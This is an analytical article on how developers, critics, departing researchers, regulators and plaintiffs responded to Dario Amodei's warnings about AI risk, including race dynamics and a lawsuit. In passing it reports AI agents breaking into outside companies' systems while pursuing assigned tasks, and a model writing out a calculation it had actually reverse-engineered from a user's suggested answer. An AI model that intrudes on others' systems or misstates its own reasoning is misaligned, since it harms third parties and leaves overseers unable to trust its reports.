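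In his November essay, Amodei wrote that any federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought any federal override of state laws on the most powerful models should be as narrow as possible. In the United States, only states have so far passed laws specifically for these models. If Congress replaced those laws with a weak federal standard, developers could have fewer legal duties than they had in December 2026.

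## How other developers and researchers responded

Most of the best-known responses to Amodei's warning addressed his later statements, such as the April 2025 essay, a forecast about jobs that May, and his 2026 essays. Ezra Klein, however, challenged him directly in April 2024. Rival developers mostly shared his view that nobody fully understands these models. People disagreed much more about how dangerous this lack of understanding was, and about whether someone who believed the warning should run an AI company.

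### Agreement from competitors

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman was asked about the subject at a United Nations conference in Geneva on May 30, 2024, seven weeks after the Klein interview. "We certainly have not solved interpretability," he said. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, asked whether that was a reason not to release more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands a person's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people can follow rules and explain their thinking.

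Altman, who was not responding to Amodei, accepted the same premise but drew a calmer conclusion. His comparison of models to people holds only if a model's explanations are as informative as a person's. Anthropic's researchers later found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out a calculation but had actually worked backwards from the answer the user suggested. People also make up reasons for what they do, but employers and courts have long experience of judging when to believe them.

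Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, made a similar admission on the television programme 60 Minutes on April 20, 2025, a few days before Amodei published his essay on interpretability. He explained that engineers design a system with certain abilities in mind, but that it learns others from its data. "We don't program that in," he said, and he agreed that this would worry people.

In May 2025, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the most detailed reply to the essay itself. He supported more work on interpretability but doubted that it could provide highly reliable safeguards.

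By September 2026 some competitors agreed that development should slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called it risky to race towards models that build improved versions of themselves. Pachocki favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. He also thought that more powerful AI would be needed to make later AI safe, which is a reason to keep building.

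Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on September 12. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would adopt one of Amodei's proposals, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Musk's company SpaceX also develops AI, but his remark did not commit it to any action.

### Critics who thought the danger overstated

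Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argued in part that language models were still far less capable than a cat in important ways, an argument that depends on his doubts about scaling.

In a February 2024 interview with TIME, two months before Amodei spoke to Klein, Yann LeCun also called it a fallacy that a system, however capable, would want to take control because it is intelligent. He said the cleverest people are not usually the ones who try to dominate others.

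The incidents of 2026 give LeCun some support. Anthropic found no sign that its models were seeking power when they broke into outside companies' systems. They broke in because they were pursuing an assigned task and discounted the evidence that their targets were real. But a model can escape its developers' control without seeking power, so LeCun's argument addresses only part of Amodei's warning.

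Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Amodei at a technology conference in Paris in June 2025, mainly in response to Amodei's forecast the previous month that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything he says" and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang thought companies should develop AI in the open if they wanted it to be safe.

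Amodei angrily denied this on the Big Technology podcast in July 2025, saying he had never suggested that Anthropic should be the only company to build AI. His remarks from 2024 support his denial. He had told Klein that he was uncomfortable with so much power in private hands, and he had told Lex Fridman that he wanted other companies to copy Anthropic's safety work. But Huang was exaggerating a view Amodei does hold, that some of his competitors are less careful than Anthropic. Amodei uses this view to justify staying in the race.

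Huang's point about openness is stronger. Outside researchers need a model's parameters to study its internals, so a company that publishes them lets far more people look for problems. But the company can no longer withdraw the model if they find one. Huang also had a commercial interest in the argument, since Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China and Amodei wanted the American government to forbid it.

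### The charge of regulatory capture

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to shape regulation for its own benefit. He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Sacks was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, described AI as a mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine.

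Amodei replied a week later in a public statement that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed to SB 53, the California transparency law that Anthropic had supported, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

That threshold is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups. Anthropic could still gain a subtler advantage, because a law that requires what it already does will cost it less than it costs a rival that has to change. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their own safety policies, so the advantage over its closest competitors was probably small. In 2024 Anthropic also asked California's legislators to make SB 1047 less strict about enforcing precautions in advance, which doesn't fit well with the charge that it wanted regulation to keep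 others out.

Sacks could have made a stronger case by pointing to export controls on chips. Amodei has campaigned for these controls for years, and they hold back Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic. He cites safety and national security as his reasons, and he may well be sincere, but the policy would help his company either way.

Some critics accuse the companies of the opposite. After the hacking incidents of 2026, JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, said that AI companies "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then ask for help when the dangers arrive. Branch named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's record is more mixed than either critic allowed, since it tried to weaken one California bill and campaigned for the next.

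Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, provides better evidence of whether people there believe what they say. He told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning was unlikely to raise their value.

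Concern about extinction also goes well beyond the companies' staff. Nolan cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10 percent when the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI. The researchers answered before Amodei was well known, so his warnings can't have produced their views. Their estimates are still only opinions, and they could all be sincere but mistaken.

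### Critics who thought the warning too weak

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, responded to Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He liked much of it and credited Amodei for discussing the risks at all. But he thought Amodei was in effect telling readers that AI might kill everyone and that they should not take this too seriously or do anything too burdensome about it. He disliked the phrase "autonomy risks" because he thought it made the possible end of humanity sound "very nice and civilized".

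Mowshowitz also thought Amodei had misrepresented people who were more worried by writing that they assumed an AI would focus completely on a single narrow goal. He quoted a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he uses the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips because it is easy to explain. He argued that a machine with a hundred different goals would have the same reason to seize resources, because resources help with nearly any goal.

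Another complaint was that Amodei had imagined a country of geniuses in a datacenter but treated their abilities as fixed. Mowshowitz expected such systems to start building better AI at once, so the situation Amodei was analysing would be brief. Eight months later, Amodei gave AI's growing role in AI development as one of his main reasons for wanting to slow down.

The most damaging criticism in Mowshowitz's post came from Harlan Stewart, who compared two statements about the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would have to wait for stronger evidence of danger. Stewart thought Amodei had reversed the company's principle.

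Anthropic's 2023 statement described its own caution, while Amodei was discussing measures that governments would impose on everyone. But the burden of proof matters most when evidence is unclear, as it was for some of Anthropic's models by February 2026. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, but Amodei did not want legislators to apply the same rule to the industry.

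By September, Amodei thought he had the evidence. He told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down". He had therefore kept to the standard he set in January, but his critics had wanted him to act before AI agents began attacking real companies.

### Researchers who left

Several Anthropic employees resigned in 2026, but not all for the same reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led work on safeguards, left on February 9. His letter warned of AI together with "a whole series of interconnected crises", according to NE Herald's *'World in peril': Anthropic Safeguards head Mrinank Sharma quits* (2026). This warning is too broad to be treated as much of a judgment on Anthropic.

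Coxon was more specific when he resigned on September 8. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to be first because they believed no other company would be as responsible.

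The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explained that Coxon considered the safety research inadequate to the pressure the researchers worked under, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast a competitor, but he expected a company under pressure to race to eventually "cut corners". He also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on.

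Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic confirmed part of his account, according to Nolan. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said the most senior employees were the most concerned.

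Joe Benton, who had worked on a safety team at Anthropic, announced three days after Coxon that he had left "to hold AI companies accountable", the Associated Press reported. Benton wrote that many safety researchers wanted to do the right thing but felt their companies were trapped in a race.

Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million views when Forlini (2026) objected in Fortune that it did not explain what anyone should do. Yoshua Bengio (2026) offered an answer a month later in an open letter of October 8, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which asked researchers to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be "pushing humanity towards the brink".

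Bengio testified beside Amodei in the Senate in 2023, and both addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. By Bengio's account, Altman and Amodei gave speeches there that were very similar to his own. In his speech, Bengio complained that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". The letter went further and argued that the chief executives did not behave like people who believed they had a choice.

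Bengio admitted that he too had once believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He also acknowledged that employees have a good reason to stay, because they have far more information than the public and can use it to bring about change. He was recruiting for an alternative, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

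Whether resigning helps depends partly on who replaces those who leave. If less worried researchers replace the most worried ones, a company could become more reckless. But Coxon reached millions of people in two days, which he could not have done by objecting in a meeting. Some employees have tried to apply pressure without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

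### Why he builds what he fears

Coxon and Bengio both made versions of the central charge against Amodei, that someone should not build the systems if they believe his warning.

The charge draws on his own statements. In 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). He thinks nobody can yet examine a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers, and he says competition keeps companies from waiting until they can. Yet he co-founded Anthropic, one of the strongest competitors. Each time it releases a better model, OpenAI and Google have another reason to hurry, so he is adding to the pressure he blames for the danger.

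Some critics conclude that Amodei can't really believe his own warning. In mid-2025 LeCun wrote that someone who feared AI and kept building it must either be "intellectually dishonest" or think that only he was wise enough to be trusted with it. Coxon and Bengio assumed that Amodei was sincere and argued that he was acting wrongly. The evidence from Anthropic's own staff makes dishonesty less likely, but it makes the moral charge more serious, because a person who sees a danger clearly has less excuse for adding to it.

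In an April 2024 interview, reproduced as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, Klein observed that companies had said they must build models to make them safe, and had then ended up racing one another. He said there was "always a reason" to continue.

Klein's comparison with the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet" came later in the conversation and was about power. He doubted that any of the AI executives who voiced unease about their power would give it up when the time came. Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic and would not want that investment nationalised. He also recalled that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days. Klein was convinced that the dispute was not about safety, but he thought it showed that a board's off switch would not work, since the staff could simply have rebuilt the company at Microsoft.

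Amodei told Klein he was right to be sceptical. He suggested that at ASL-4 a company might consider handing its most dangerous capabilities to the government "without fully turning off the commercial tap". In his forecast for that level, he took up Klein's joke and said that "not now" did not mean "when I'm old and gray".

Because Anthropic never finished defining ASL-4 and rewrote its policy in February 2026, nobody can say with confidence whether the time Amodei had in mind has come. Klein was worried about this kind of postponement.

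Amodei defended building the models by telling Klein that effective safety research requires the larger ones, and that "if we don't make models, someone less safe will". He has also argued, to Klein and more fully to Fridman, that a company that sets a good example can lead other companies to follow it.

### Safety research and the largest models

There is good evidence that some safety research needs very capable models. Researchers could not have used the small systems of 2020 to study how a model recognises that it is being tested, or how an agent justifies an attack over many hours. A laboratory that studied only those small systems would have missed many of the problems that matter now.

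This does not show that a safety researcher has to build the models. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access their employees have. If that works, a researcher could study OpenAI's newest model without starting a rival company. Amodei could fairly reply that no company offered such access when he founded Anthropic in 2021, and that an outsider who has it still can't change how a model is trained.

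It also doesn't show that a safety-focused company needs the best model in the world. Interpretability researchers were about six months behind the newest models when Amodei spoke to Klein, so they could have done their work at a company that stayed six months behind its competitors. But the problem was money, which such a company would find harder to raise. Amodei estimated that the models companies were training in early 2024 would cost close to $1 billion each. Selling models pays for research on them, but customers tend to want the best ones.

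Klein suggested that if people must build these systems to understand them, perhaps a government regulator should build its own. Amodei thought some governments would, but foresaw practical difficulties, such as hiring people under government rules to train a $100 billion model. He was more confident that governments should use and adapt existing models. In effect, he thought regulators could learn enough from someone else's model, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had to build its own.

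### Whether someone less careful would build them anyway

The best evidence for this part of the defence comes from Anthropic's history. The company had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the boom Amodei had feared began anyway. Anthropic's decision may have delayed it by a few months at most.

But a company's presence also changes the race. Suppose that, without Anthropic, the first company to build powerful AI would have a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If Anthropic enters with a one-in-three chance of being first, and is careful enough that its own risk is only 15 percent, the overall risk falls to about 22 percent. If the extra competition then makes every company hurry enough to add more than 3.3 percentage points to its own risk, the overall risk is higher than it would have been without Anthropic.

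That calculation assumes only the winner matters. If any company's model could cause the catastrophe, adding a careful company increases the total risk unless it makes the others safer. Two companies that each run an independent 10 percent risk have a combined risk of 19 percent. A third company with a 5 percent risk raises the total to about 23 percent. To bring it back to 19 percent, the third company would have to influence the other two enough to cut each one's risk to about 7.7 percent.

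These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that Amodei has to assume Anthropic is considerably safer than its competitors and will either win or make them safer too.

Bengio rejects the argument altogether. He says each American company claims it must get there first because only it will use AI morally, and that the companies make much the same claim about the United States and China. He thinks "neither country and none of the companies" are prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, even the most careful company is not careful enough, and Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence makes this view hard to dismiss.

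### Whether a good example spreads

Amodei told Klein that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was already having an effect. OpenAI had published a similar policy three months later, the head of Google DeepMind had said his company was working on its own version, and Amodei had heard informally that Microsoft might be too. The timing supports his claim, but it also coincides with the schedule of international summits on AI.

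| Company | First safety policy of this kind | Government event around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Six weeks before the British summit at Bletchley Park |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Nearly seven weeks after Bletchley Park |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Four days before the summit in Seoul |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | February 2025 | The Paris summit, the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul |

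OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably borrowed from Anthropic, because their policies share its basic design of capability thresholds tied to safeguards. The research organisation now called METR had helped to develop that design and was recommending it to everyone, so Anthropic does not deserve all the credit. The companies that published policies in February 2025 had promised governments that they would do so by then, which explains their timing better than Anthropic's example does. Amodei's 2024 warnings cannot have led to Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's, because both policies came before the warnings.

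Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause, at least for cases where it believed it lacked a significant lead, according to a summary by the law firm Cravath (2026). Anthropic may have reached that position independently, but a race to the top should not have led both companies to weaken their policies.

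### Interpretability at other companies

Amodei's claim that Anthropic inspired rivals to set up interpretability teams is partly true. Chris Olah had led such work at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, so OpenAI did not get the idea from its competitor. Anthropic had more influence on Google DeepMind's team. Nanda had worked with Olah at Anthropic before he joined DeepMind, and his team built on Anthropic's published methods. In July 2024, the team released a large free collection of sparse autoencoders for DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models.

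OpenAI published its sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet. The work would have taken longer than that, so both companies must already have been pursuing it. In May, OpenAI had disbanded its team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic.

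In the April 2025 essay, Amodei urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into interpretability. He added that Anthropic intended to make interpretability a commercial advantage and that rivals who disliked this should invest more themselves. Their later choices don't show that this argument persuaded them. In November 2025, OpenAI published research on training models with far fewer connections so that people could read their circuits more easily. Within weeks, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. Companies do not regularly disclose how many people work on interpretability, so outsiders can't tell whether these teams grew as a share of company staff.

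### Who moved first on slowing down

Altman's promise on September 12, 2026, is the clearest case of a competitor responding to an Amodei warning, because he made it in reply to Amodei's essay, on the same day. But Amodei was joining an existing movement. The employees' letter dated from July, Pachocki had called for slower development on September 6, and Coxon had resigned on September 8. They were all reacting to many of the same events, especially the hacking incidents. OpenAI might have made a similar promise even if Amodei had stayed silent.

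Making a promise is also easier than changing conduct. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated the incidents. But that same week, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Later that month Jasper Jackson, a writer for the newsletter Transformer, approved of scrapping another OpenAI model, Astra 6.1, but argued that OpenAI should not be the one to decide.

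### The warnings in court

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the date and the parties. Swenson, who first reported the case for the Associated Press, wrote that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

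The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair competition. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the threat has forced them to divert money and staff from other work. As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology might someday destroy humanity.

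In the complaint, the plaintiffs also challenge the claim that someone else would build these systems anyway, writing that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. An order against all five companies at once would remove much of the problem Amodei describes, because none of them would fall behind the other four, but it would not bind developers in China.

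The executives' statements are weaker evidence than the attacks. A chief executive's estimate of a one-in-four chance of disaster is a belief about the future and does not establish that a particular product is unlawful now. If a court gave such remarks much weight, other executives would have a reason to keep their fears private, and the public would learn less about the risks.

Companies that sell shares to the public can't easily stay silent about AI's risks, however, because American securities law requires them to disclose serious risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks from AI, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. A privately owned developer has no such duty to the public and could avoid making statements that future plaintiffs might quote.
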